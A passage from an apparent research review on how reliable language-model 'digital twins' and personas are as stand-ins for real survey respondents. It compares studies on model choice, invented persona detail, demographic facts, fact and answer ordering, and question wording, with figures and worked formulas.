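These errors are too large for individual mistakes to have cancelled out. Each of the three surveys had about 3,400 to 6,700 respondents, so mistakes equally likely to go either way would have left the totals within a few points of the truth. The average error was 12 points, so many twins must have been wrong in the same direction. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), for example, Trump's simulated approval rating was 46% in both January and April, while the real one fell from 37% to 34%. The simulation was within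 3 points for Democrats but up to 19 points too high for Republicans, whose views had changed most.

The twins' answers also lacked variety. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Asked whether China or the United States gains more from their trade, 98% of twins said China, compared with 42% of real adults (Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion*, 2026). One plausible reason is that a model asked for a single answer tends to give the most likely one. If that answer is the same for almost everyone, almost every twin will give it, even if a large minority of real people would not.

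Pew's most relevant test for a dispute about settings was a change of model. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 simulated the same 6,700 people on the January survey. Their average errors were fairly close, at 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT, but they described different publics:

| Share of US adults who | Human survey | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
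|---|---|---|---|
| say abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| say most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| are dissatisfied with the way things are going | 69% | 70% | 100% |

An organizer using GPT would have missed a real majority on abortion, and an organizer using Opus would have missed one on clear solutions. Pew Research Center found no kind of question on which one model was reliably better, so an organizer couldn't have known which model to use for each topic.

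The two models also used the scales differently. GPT tended to choose answers near the ends, such as "extremely" or "not at all", and Opus chose answers nearer the middle. In the human survey, 68% of adults were concerned about the price of gasoline, half of them "very" and half "somewhat". Nearly all of both models' twins were concerned, but most of GPT's were "very concerned" and most of Opus's only "somewhat". An organizer who counted both answers as support would get similar estimates from the two models, both far too high. Counting only "very concerned" would give a high estimate from GPT and a low one from Opus.

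Defenders of approval predictions can reply that many of Pew's questions were about current events, and that an opinion that has changed since a model's training is harder to predict than one that follows from what a person has just written. They can also point out that the 71 extra variables came from a survey, so the twins never had a participant's own account of their reasons. Pew Research Center notes that asking a model directly for a group's overall figures is generally more accurate than adding up individual twins, but this doesn't help here because an approval prediction, like a twin's answer, is about one person. Pew runs human surveys and says it sees no substitute for them, so it isn't neutral, but its error figures come from a comparison with published survey waves and don't depend on that opinion.

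### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that changing the configuration can change the predictions, but they disagree about how large a shift an organizer should expect. The swings in Cummins's studies and the 14-point gap on abortion came from changing models, temperatures or large parts of the prompt. A defender can accept these results and still expect a light paraphrase to move predictions by less than the error the process already tolerates. A critic would answer that organizers do choose among models and profiles, so the larger changes matter too.

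The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. If some predictions rise and others fall, predicted support may stay about the same, but a configuration that moves most people's predictions towards the middle of the scale, as Opus did, can move support for a statement across a cut-off.

There is also disagreement about whether richer participant data would remove the problem. Cummins's configurations ranked people better with fuller profiles, but half of the ten best configurations in the second study used the shorter set of answers, and two models given Pew's long profiles still reversed a majority. None of these prompts contained a participant's own words on the subject. Defenders can reasonably say that their recommended approach is still largely untested in this respect, but that also means they can't yet claim it is stable.

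Finally, the two sides disagree about whether checks would catch a harmful shift before anyone relied on the result. Defenders would compare predictions with real votes and keep the configurations that do well. Cummins's results with 500 survey respondents suggest this can work when the questions stay the same. Newly written statements have no votes to check against, and success on older ones may not carry over, since Pew's two models did well on almost entirely different questions.

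## What the persona description says, and who wrote it

Cummins and Pew Research Center took the facts in their prompts from real people. Many other silicon samples start with a few census facts and have a language model invent the rest of each person, including a job, hobbies, beliefs and habits. The added detail makes the description read more like a real person, so one might expect the model's answers to be more realistic too.

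### Detail that a model invents

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas. For each US state they drew 1,000 sets of census facts, in combinations that match the real population. Six open models then expanded these facts to different degrees:

| Persona type | Contents | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Nothing |
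| Objective tabular | Also income, education, occupation and industry | A choice from fixed census categories |
| Subjective tabular | Also political affiliation, leisure preferences and similar traits | Open-ended entries |
| Descriptive | A free-form portrait based on the census facts | Everything beyond those facts |

A model then answered questions as each persona, starting with its vote in the 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, personas with only census facts gave the result closest to the real one. As the share of model-written detail grew, the simulated electorate moved further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The Republican candidate actually won 31 of the 50. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, even though both results were probably in the models' training data.

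The drift also appeared when Li and colleagues had models answer as personas that other models had written, so it didn't depend on a model reading its own writing. It extended beyond elections. With more invented detail, the personas increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, a humanities degree to a science degree, and the film *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these choices, so the results show which way the personas moved but not whether they moved away from the public.

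Invented detail adds no information about real people. Write X for the census facts, D for the detail that a model invents from them, and Y for the opinion of a real person to whom those facts apply. The model produced D from X alone, so

P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X).

An ideal predictor would therefore ignore D, but the prompt presents D as fact, and the answering model uses it as evidence. If the invented details favored each side at random, their effects would mostly cancel out in the totals. But the same model writes every persona from the same instructions, so any slant in its writing recurs across the sample. Even a small slant can change the majority. Suppose a state would split 52 to 48 for the Republican, and the added detail switches one in 20 Republican personas to the Democrat but doesn't switch any Democratic personas. The Republican share falls to 49.4%, which makes the Democrat the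 predicted winner.

To find where the slant comes from, Li and colleagues used software to score the personas' emotional tone. The more a model wrote, the more positive and subjective the text became. The free-form portraits were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", with little about hardship. Li and colleagues think this warm, emotional picture of people skews the answers, especially on social issues. That is plausible, but they show only that tone and answers change together. The slant may also arise more directly, because the subjective personas include a political affiliation that the model fills in. If it writes "Democrat" too often, the votes will lean Democratic whatever the tone.

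The drift can also be to the right. Yi-34B leaned clearly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election, and Pew's twins, whose prompts described real people, overestimated Trump's approval rating. An organizer therefore can't assume a leftward error and subtract it.

### Facts the organizer adds or leaves out

An organizer who uses only true facts still has to decide which ones to include. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) measured what a person's demographic record contributes when the prompt also contains some of that person's answers. They used 1,000 respondents to a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 respondents to a 2023 survey on national identity. Every prompt included eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. Some prompts added 15 demographic facts about the respondent, some added the 15 facts of another respondent chosen at random, and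 some added no profile. The main results are for the median of eleven open models.

For individual answers, the correct profile reduced the error by only 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other. The error here is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities the model gave to each option and what the person chose. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra gained about twice as much as the median open model, but their gains were still small. Eight answers already give a model most of the information it can get from demographics.

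Profiles hardly changed the totals either. Across the models, the predicted distribution of answers was 22 to 51 percentage points from the real one, meaning that this share of the answers would have to change for the two to match. Adding the right profile closed less than one point of that gap. A stranger's profile had about the same effect, so most of this small gain came from having some profile in the prompt. The exception was GPT-6.1 Terra, where a stranger's profile produced only a third of the gain.

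The correct profile mattered most for differences between groups. In the Pew survey, Wang and colleagues found 1,281 cases where two groups of respondents clearly differed by at least 5 points. The median model reproduced 22.6% of these differences when given only the eight answers, 41.8% with the correct profile, and 11.6% with a stranger's profile.

The prompts with mismatched profiles also show that the model mostly followed the income stated in the prompt. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 51 points when they sorted the predictions by stated income, but only 2 points when they sorted the same predictions by the respondents' real incomes, even though each prompt contained eight answers from the real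 respondent. A synthetic survey can therefore reproduce a well-known difference between rich and poor respondents while using very little of the information about each individual.

Removing facts from the prompt mainly hurt the comparisons that depended on them. Cutting 15 facts to ten lowered the share of differences reproduced only from 41.8% to 40.0%. But religion was among the five facts removed, and the share for differences between religious groups fell from 23% to 13%. The researchers removed facts cumulatively, in one fixed order, so the other four missing facts may account for part of that drop. At later steps, the share fell by 7.6 to 14 points for differences tied to a removed fact, and by at most 2.5 points for those tied to facts still in the prompt.

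Including a fact such as religion in the prompt doesn't guarantee that predicted opinion moves in the right direction, though. Catholics in the Pew survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate income in retirement. With religion in the prompt, seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this. Overall, the models reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Opinions on AI norms are attitudes, so predictions of support broken down by religion or race are particularly suspect.

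The audit also included synthetic personas, and the results resembled the drift that Li and colleagues reported. Personas with four facts improved the totals about as much as the respondents' own records did. When Wang and colleagues expanded the same personas to nine facts, adding details such as exact age, occupation and city, the totals became less accurate than with no profile.

### Relevant facts, and the comparison with no persona

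If a standard list of demographics adds so little, a list chosen for each question might do better. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, using two US and two German surveys with 1,528 to 5,246 participants each. They picked 20 questions from each survey, half on which people largely agreed and half on which they were divided. For each question, they built personas from five other items in the same survey, which could be attitudes or behaviour as well as demographics. Six open models then predicted the answers.

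They compared several ways to pick the five items. One simple method took the items whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the target question. Another had the language model choose from the text of all the questions. The correlation method worked better, and the models' choices were unstable. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model in the test, picked its most frequent choice in 58% of runs on average. When models instead scored each item's importance from 0 to 100, the rankings from repeated runs agreed only weakly to moderately, at 0.25 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

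Every selection method brought the predicted totals closer to the real ones than a prompt with no persona did. Personas worked best on questions that divided people, and prompts without a persona worked best where most people agreed. Fröhling and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model without a persona tends to give the majority view. Extra facts would then be needed when people disagree, but would only add noise when nearly everyone holds that view.

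The best method requires human answers to the target question, so an organizer can't use it for a newly written statement, which nobody has voted on. The nearest substitute is to find an older question on the same subject and see which facts about people correlated with their answers to it.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, got a less favourable result with one of the same surveys, the US part of the World Values Survey. They ran 31 questions with and without a persona of up to eight demographic facts, for more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The models were small, and one was old. With the persona, the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's fell from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and rose from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant.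 Random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

A few questions, such as confidence in the United Nations, accounted for most of the change in these averages. Results also changed more for some small groups than for the sample as a whole. With Llama, exact matches rose from 32.9% to 36.2% for the 45 least educated respondents and fell from 36.3% to 34.0% for about 95 Christians outside the main denominations. Taday Morocho and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt, so chance may explain part of these differences.

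The findings conflict less than they seem to. Fröhling and colleagues chose facts that were relevant to each question, while Taday Morocho and colleagues gave the same kinds of demographic facts every time. They also measured different things, totals in one case and individual answers in the other. A persona can improve the totals while making individual predictions worse. Suppose that 60% of people approve of a statement and that a model without personas always predicts approval. It is right about 60% of people, but predicted support is 100%. Now suppose that personas make it predict approval for 60% of people picked at random. Predicted support is exactly right, but the model is correct for only

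0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of people. Something like this happened in the audit by Wang and colleagues when they left out the eight earlier answers. Both the right profiles and strangers' profiles brought the totals 8 to 10 points closer to the real ones, but with strangers' profiles the models reproduced only about 1% of the real group differences. Part of the improvement that Fröhling and colleagues found may likewise come from variety in the prompts. It can't be the whole explanation, because facts correlated with the target question worked better than other facts.

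### Long descriptions from real people

The natural reply to all this is that eight demographic facts, or even five well-chosen ones, are a poor substitute for knowing someone. The best evidence for that reply comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, who have since rerun their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on social issues. The same people took several surveys, then answered the main questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave the model different descriptions of each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour:

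| What the prompt contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The participant's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: the participant's own answers two weeks later* | 79.5% |

The demographic personas agreed with the person 61% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% from choosing the most common answer for everybody. They agreed more often, 75% of the time, with a simulation that had no information about the person. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, agreement was 73% with the person and 64% with that simulation.

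The participants' own paragraphs were no more useful than demographics. They covered background and personality, and a description in the participant's own words doesn't seem to help if it has little to do with the questions. The interviews contained more relevant information. Even after Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

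After the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. When a model condensed the transcripts into bullet points, accuracy was 68.7%. Having a model summarize what someone said therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly, unlike having a model invent details, as in Li and colleagues' study.

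The longer descriptions also brought the average predicted answer to a question closer to the real average. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations with demographics alone and 0.16 with the interview and the survey answers. The spread of the predictions rose too, from 70% to 87% of the spread of the real answers.

### Why detailed twins can fail to be more accurate

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, got much more disappointing results from even longer descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, to create a digital twin of that person. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins and compared them on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

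The twins scored about 75% for individual accuracy, but personas with only 14 demographic facts did about as well (p = 0.37 for the difference). The twins were also no better at estimating the average answer in the population. They missed it by 0.35 standard deviations on average, roughly the error expected from asking ten random people. The extra information did improve the correlation between predicted and real answers across people, but the average correlation was still only about 0.2. It also made the twins' answers more varied, but they were still less varied than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

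The studies' results differ partly because they measure accuracy differently. On most survey questions, Park and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly. Peng and colleagues took the average distance between predicted and real answers, divided it by the range of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting a 5 for someone who answers 4 counts as 83% accurate. Random guessing scores 63% on this measure, which leaves less room to show an improvement.

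Correlation can also rise without any reduction in error. Let b be the gap between the average prediction and the average real answer. Let s_T and s_H be the standard deviations of the twins' answers and the human answers, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

average squared error = b² + s_T² + s_H² − 2·r·s_T·s_H.

Suppose the human answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the predictions are half a point too high on average. Demographic personas give similar answers for everyone, so let s_T be 0.5 and r be 0.1. The error is

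0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 − 0.15 = 2.60.

Now suppose that a detailed description doubles the spread of the predictions to 1.0 and triples the correlation to 0.3. The error is

0.25 + 1.00 + 2.25 − 0.90 = 2.60.

The detailed predictions distinguish people better, but they are also further from the middle, and with a correlation of only 0.3, many are off in the wrong direction. Peng and colleagues used absolute rather than squared errors, but the same trade-off applies. For one of their outcomes, a measure of how little control people feel they have, going from demographics to the full description raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

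The content of the descriptions probably matters as much as the choice of measure. More than half of the 500 questions used to build the digital twins came from personality tests, and another 85 tested cognitive abilities. The new studies covered subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms, and a personality score does little to predict someone's view of hiring algorithms. But Park and colleagues predicted views on politics, religion and family from interviews and survey answers that covered many of the same subjects. This fits Fröhling and colleagues' finding that a few facts correlated with the question work best.

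The study by Park and colleagues also supports this explanation. They had their simulations predict how participants would behave in five economic games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. The interviews were as long as before but contained little about how people act when money is at stake. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, so the extra information didn't help.

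The difference in models may also contribute. Park and colleagues found that the richest descriptions corrected less of the error in average answers with the older GPT-4o than with Claude Opus 5.5. However, Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and several other models and got their best results overall from GPT-4.1, so newer models don't always do better.

### Approval predictions from participants' own words

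The descriptions in the abortion pilot by Fish and colleagues were the kind that worked best in these studies, because they dealt with the same subject as the statements. They were much shorter than the interviews, but that should not be a serious weakness. The longest were roughly the length of a fifth of an average interview in the study by Park and colleagues, about 1,300 words, and they covered one topic instead of a person's whole life.

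A general description of a person is less promising, even one in their own words. This is a risk for a platform such as HABERMOLT, where an agent uses the same memory of its user in every deliberation. If the memory covers the user's job and personality but not the issue, the predictions may be little better than those from a demographic persona. An agent that fills such gaps with plausible guesses would do what the persona-writing models did for Li and colleagues, except that the user can read and correct the memory.

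Organizers also have a reason to leave demographics out of a prompt that already contains relevant answers. Wang and colleagues found that adding demographics to such a prompt improves individual predictions little, and that the predictions tend to follow the demographic label. The organizer can still use demographic records afterwards to report results by group, though models miss even more of the real differences between groups when the prompt omits demographics. Leaving them out also helps protect privacy. In the public file of the Pew survey, the eight answers in a prompt singled out 18% of respondents, and adding four demographic facts raised this to 90%.

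Even good descriptions leave an error in the overall level of predicted ratings, which affects predicted support. As a rough guide, suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and real support for a statement is 50%. Park and colleagues found that demographic personas were off by 0.31 standard deviations on average. If every prediction were too high by that much, predicted support would be 62%. The error of 0.16 that remained when the prompt contained the interview and survey answers would give 56%. The error of 0.35 in the study by Peng and colleagues would give 64%, and detailed descriptions did not reduce it.

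For AI norms, that error may have a consistent direction. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers that were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than those of the people they represented, and they rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. Their answers correlated with people's more strongly than average on questions about technology and especially weakly on political ones, and a proposal to restrict hiring algorithms by law involves both subjects. An organizer might therefore rank people reasonably well by how much they care about the issue but still underestimate how many want the restriction.

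## Question wording, answer order and the order of facts about a person

Adding or removing facts about a participant, as in the studies above, changes the information the model has. An organizer also makes choices that don't change that information, such as whether to mention a person's age before or after their politics, or which answer option to list first. A model that used only the information in the prompt would give the same predictions whatever the order.

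### The same facts in a hundred orders

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict whether 200 respondents from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, supported each of 30 policies. The prompts gave each respondent's demographic details and political ideology. The researchers shuffled the order of these facts 100 times, without changing the facts or their wording, and recorded predicted support for every policy each time.

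Predicted support varied most on an abortion item about exceptions for rape, incest and the mother's life, from 21.2% to 41.1%. For joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, it ranged from 44.4% to 58.4%. The range spanned at least 10 percentage points for 13 of the 30 policies and included 50% for two.

These are the extremes of 100 attempts. For a typical policy, predicted support had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the orders, so two orders picked at random would differ by a little over 2 points on average. For the abortion item, they would differ by about 4.5 points. An organizer who tries many orders and keeps a favourite can exploit the full range, but picking one order without looking at the results risks a much smaller shift.

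Some of the spread would have appeared without any shuffling, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Shor and colleagues report neither the temperature nor any repeat runs with the facts in a fixed order, so they don't separate the effect of order from this noise. It is possible to work out a ceiling for the noise, though. If average predicted support is p and the 200 answers are independent, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of at most

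√(p(1 − p) / 200).

The last column of this table applies the formula to five of the policies:

| Policy | Average support | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation | Ceiling for chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion: rape, incest, mother's life | 30.6% | 21.2% | 41.1% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Abortion: life of mother | 22.7% | 13.3% | 32.0% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Increase mental health support | 93.1% | 86.9% | 97.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
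| Join the TPP | 52.1% | 44.4% | 58.4% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Increase border patrol | 34.6% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Four of the 30 policies, including the first three here, varied more than chance would allow, so the order of the facts probably did affect them. The published percentages can't all come from 200 answers, which would give only multiples of 0.5%. Some answers are probably missing, but about a third would have to be missing for chance to explain the 4.0 points on the first abortion item. The TPP result is below its ceiling and could be entirely noise. It could also be mostly an order effect, because the ceiling is calculated as if the model's answers were equally uncertain for every respondent. The border patrol result shows how far below the ceiling the noise can be.

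The two abortion items whose predictions moved most are middle positions, which people on either side of the issue might accept or reject. Party and ideology don't determine how someone would answer them, so the model may have given the possible answers nearly equal probabilities for many respondents. Statements written as compromises could have the same problem.

The exact figures may not be reliable. The paper compares the accuracy of many models but tested the shuffling only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023. It is also an unfinished draft, dated 14 January 2026, with missing citations, an empty conclusion, and only a chart and a table for this experiment. This model also had a bigger problem than the order of the facts. Across the 30 policies, its estimates of support were about 10 points away from the real survey results on average, and that error would remain even if the organizer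 always used the same order.

### Rewriting a list as a sentence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did measure the noise, using newer models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict how real respondents to the General Social Survey had answered ten questions. The usual prompt listed seven facts about a respondent as bullet points: age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. In one variation, they rewrote the list as a single sentence beginning "a person with". In another, they kept the list but reversed the order of the answer options.

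Running the original prompt twice, without any change to it, changed 1.1% and 2.6% of predictions for the two models. Turning the list into a sentence changed about 9%, and reversing the order of the answers changed 9.8% with Sonnet and 10.8% with Haiku. Most of these changes therefore came from the form of the prompt. Both models are more than two years newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In a brief check on World Values Survey questions, reversing the answer order changed more predictions, 14.3% with Sonnet and 22.6% with Haiku. Most of those questions have a ten-point scale, where a shift from 7 to 8 counts as a changed prediction, so part of the increase may come from small shifts.

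Chen and colleagues counted how many predictions changed, but changes in opposite directions can partly cancel out in the total. If 9% of predictions cross the line between disapproval and approval, predicted support rises by one percentage point when 5% move to approval and 4% move to disapproval, and by nine points when all of them move to approval. The published flip rates are compatible with both results. They also include changes that don't cross the line, such as a move from "agree" to "strongly agree".

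The rate of changed predictions limits how much predicted support can change, to about 10 points in the US survey. How close the actual change comes to that limit depends on whether the new form shifts everyone's predictions in the same direction. There is an obvious reason why an answer's position might favour approval or disapproval, but no obvious reason why bullet points would.

### Why the position of an answer matters

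In a typical survey prompt, the model sees a list such as "A. Agree, B. Disagree" and has to produce one letter. The probability of the letter A depends partly on what the model has inferred about the participant. It can also depend on how often A follows this kind of text in the training data, and on where the option stands in the list. A simple way to write this for two options is

log-odds of "agree" = c + b when "agree" comes first,

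log-odds of "agree" = c − b when "agree" comes second.

Here c stands for the evidence about the participant's opinion and b for the advantage of the first position, including its letter. If b is negative, the second position has the advantage.

The order makes little difference for a participant with a clear opinion, because c is far from zero. But when the model is unsure about a participant, b can decide the answer. For example, a c of 0.4 on its own means a 60% chance of "agree". If b is 0.8, the chance becomes 77% with "agree" first and 40% with "agree" second.

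The effects of b add up, unlike those of random errors, because b can be much the same for every participant. Suppose a model confidently predicts that 45 of 100 participants approve of an AI norm and 45 don't, but its predictions for the other ten are uncertain. If it gives one answer per person and always favours the first option in uncertain cases, predicted support is 55% when "agree" comes first and 45% when it comes second. Switching the order changes only 10% of the predictions, close to the rates Chen and colleagues measured, but they all change in the same direction.

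In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. According to Shor and colleagues' summary, the models preferred whichever option was labeled A. Randomizing the order removed this preference, but the answers then tended to look uniformly random, regardless of model size. Much of the apparent pattern of opinion was therefore due to the option labels. In *LLM Voting*, Yang and colleagues (2024) had language models vote on projects for a city budget and found that the order of the list influenced their choices. In the Brazilian study of predicted policy choices, from the same period, swapping the two policies could also change the answer.

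Later models can favour the last option instead of the first. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and all nine favoured the last option. The effect was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. The paper is inconsistent about whether the numbers beside the answers were also reversed, so they may account for some of the effect. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model, an organizer can't correct for it by assuming that the first option always gains.

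The order of earlier questions and answers in a prompt can also affect predictions. Shor and colleagues cite studies by Zhao and colleagues (2021) and Lu and colleagues (2022) in which reordering the worked examples in a prompt could reduce a model's performance from near the best known to the level of guessing. The models in those studies are now very old, but the prompt in the abortion pilot by Fish and colleagues also puts rated examples before the statement to predict. If a model favours the answers nearest the end of the prompt, a participant whose last listed rating was a 6 could get a higher prediction than one whose last listed rating was a 1, even if their ratings were otherwise identical. The pilot's accuracy figures don't show whether this happened.

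The pilot averages over all seven ratings, which should make its predictions slightly less sensitive to changes in the prompt. When a model gives only its most likely answer, a small change in probability can turn a 4 into a 5. The same change moves the average only slightly, so the participant crosses the cut-off only if the prediction was already near it.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

Rupprecht and colleagues also changed the questions themselves by replacing five words with synonyms, paraphrasing the whole question, or introducing typing errors. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the synonyms and paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. Each model answered every version 25 times. Including the changes to the answer options, this came to 167,400 simulated interviews.

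The main measure was the share of questions for which the 25 answers to the original version and the 25 answers to the altered version had exactly the same distribution. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often achieved this for more than half of the questions, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged less than 5%. For most models, paraphrasing a question changed the answers more than replacing words with synonyms. Replacing a letter with a random or neighbouring one changed them more than swapping two letters in a word. Eight of the nine models did worst when a question was paraphrased and its answers were reversed at the same time, so testing one change at a time can underestimate the effect of an organizer rewriting a whole prompt.

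An exact match is a strict test because it also counts ordinary randomness as a failure. Suppose a model chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. If it answered the same question in two batches of 25, the batches would match exactly only about 19% of the time. The smaller models gave more random answers, so they would have scored worse even if the rewording had no effect. This makes the comparison between large and small models hard to interpret. Comparing paraphrases with synonyms is fairer, since the same model answered both.

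Rupprecht and colleagues found that exact matches also became rarer on longer scales, and they recommend short scales for this reason. For approval predictions, however, a short scale loses the finer distinctions that Fish and colleagues wanted from their seven levels. Exact matches also matter less if the organizer only needs to know which side of a cut-off a seven-point rating falls on.

The prompts in this study contained only the question and the options, so the models answered as themselves rather than as a participant. A description of a person could make a model less sensitive to phrasing by giving it a reason to prefer one answer. But the predictions that Chen and colleagues tested included descriptions and still changed, so seven demographic facts are not enough to remove the problem. None of these tests shows whether a thousand of the participant's own words would be enough.

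### A rewording that improved the answers

Changing the wording can also improve predictions. Language models tend to give socially approved answers to sensitive questions, a known problem that Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) addressed in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. They took ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and gun regulation. They wrote 5,441 profiles, the same number as the human respondents, by drawing eight characteristics at random from the survey. Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, then answered the questions as these people.

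Chapala and colleagues made all ten questions indirect, because research has found that people are more candid about unpopular opinions when a question is indirect. The original health insurance question, for example, asks whether "you" would prefer to raise, lower or keep government spending on people who can't afford cover. The reworded version asks how "this respondent" would assess the same three choices. They also removed evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" from four questions and relabelled the answers to several.

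The study compared the distribution of simulated answers with the human one, and separately calculated whether the simulated answers leaned too far towards the socially desirable option. The second measure is useful because the simulated distribution can get closer to the human one for reasons unrelated to social desirability. With the rewording, two of the three models matched the human distribution more closely and chose the desirable answers less often.

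The improvement may not carry over to other questions. When Chapala and colleagues treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, most of the average effects were no longer reliable, as often happens with only ten questions. Using the third person alone had a more dependable effect. It brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to the survey on both measures and reduced GPT-4.1 mini's tendency to give desirable answers. Reversing the meaning of a question gave mixed results, and asking for sincerity or analytical thinking had no consistent benefit.

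The cause is also uncertain. Chapala and colleagues labelled one answer as socially desirable on nine of the ten questions, and on all nine it was also the more left-wing answer. The rewording may have reduced a political lean, social desirability bias, or both.

This finding affects how an organizer should interpret a change in predicted support. If a third-person prompt gives 58% support for an AI norm and a second-person prompt gives 66%, at least one prediction is wrong, and human answers might show that the first is closer. Keeping the wording fixed would have hidden the difference without making the prediction more accurate. The risk is plausible for AI norms because many of them have an answer that sounds responsible, such as agreeing that companies should be open about their mistakes.

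### People are sensitive to wording too

Defenders of approval predictions can also point out that human opinion depends on how someone asks the question. Americans are more favourable to "assistance to the poor" than to "welfare", for example. Even if a process collected real votes on every statement, its results would depend on phrasing. On this argument, a language model that reacts to wording may be reproducing a real human tendency.

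That depends on the model reacting to the same changes as people do, in the same direction. In 2024, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested this with questions from Pew Research Center's panel. They built 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of an original and an altered version. Some of the alterations are known from decades of survey research to change people's answers:

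| Alteration | Known effect on people |
|---|---|
| Turning a choice into a leading question ("Wouldn't you agree that…?") | More people agree |
| Asking about forbidding something instead of not allowing it | Answers differ, although the result would be the same |
| Reversing the order of the answers | In written surveys, options at the top gain |
| Adding "don't know" to a scale that has a middle option | Some people leave the middle for "don't know" |
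| Removing the middle option | People move to the mild answers next to it |

The other alterations were typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. Nine models, including six versions of Llama 2 and two of GPT-3.5, answered each version of the questions 50 times. A human-like model would have shifted its answers in the known direction for all five changes in the table and kept them the same when the only change was an error.

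No model matched people on every change in the table, and every model reacted significantly to some of the typing errors. Llama 2 70B came closest to matching people. Leading questions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 5.5 points, the same direction as in people, but scrambling letters inside the words of the same set of questions moved its answers by 19 to 29 points the other way. Someone who had tested only the leading questions might have concluded that the model responded to them for the same reasons people do.

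Tjuatja and colleagues also looked at the effect of training with human feedback, which companies use to turn a raw model into a chatbot. The Llama 2 chat models were generally less sensitive than the raw versions to the changes that affect people's answers, and more sensitive to typing errors. Wording sways people less when they have firm opinions, but the researchers found no consistent similar pattern in the models. A model that matched the overall distribution of human opinion did not necessarily respond to wording as people do.

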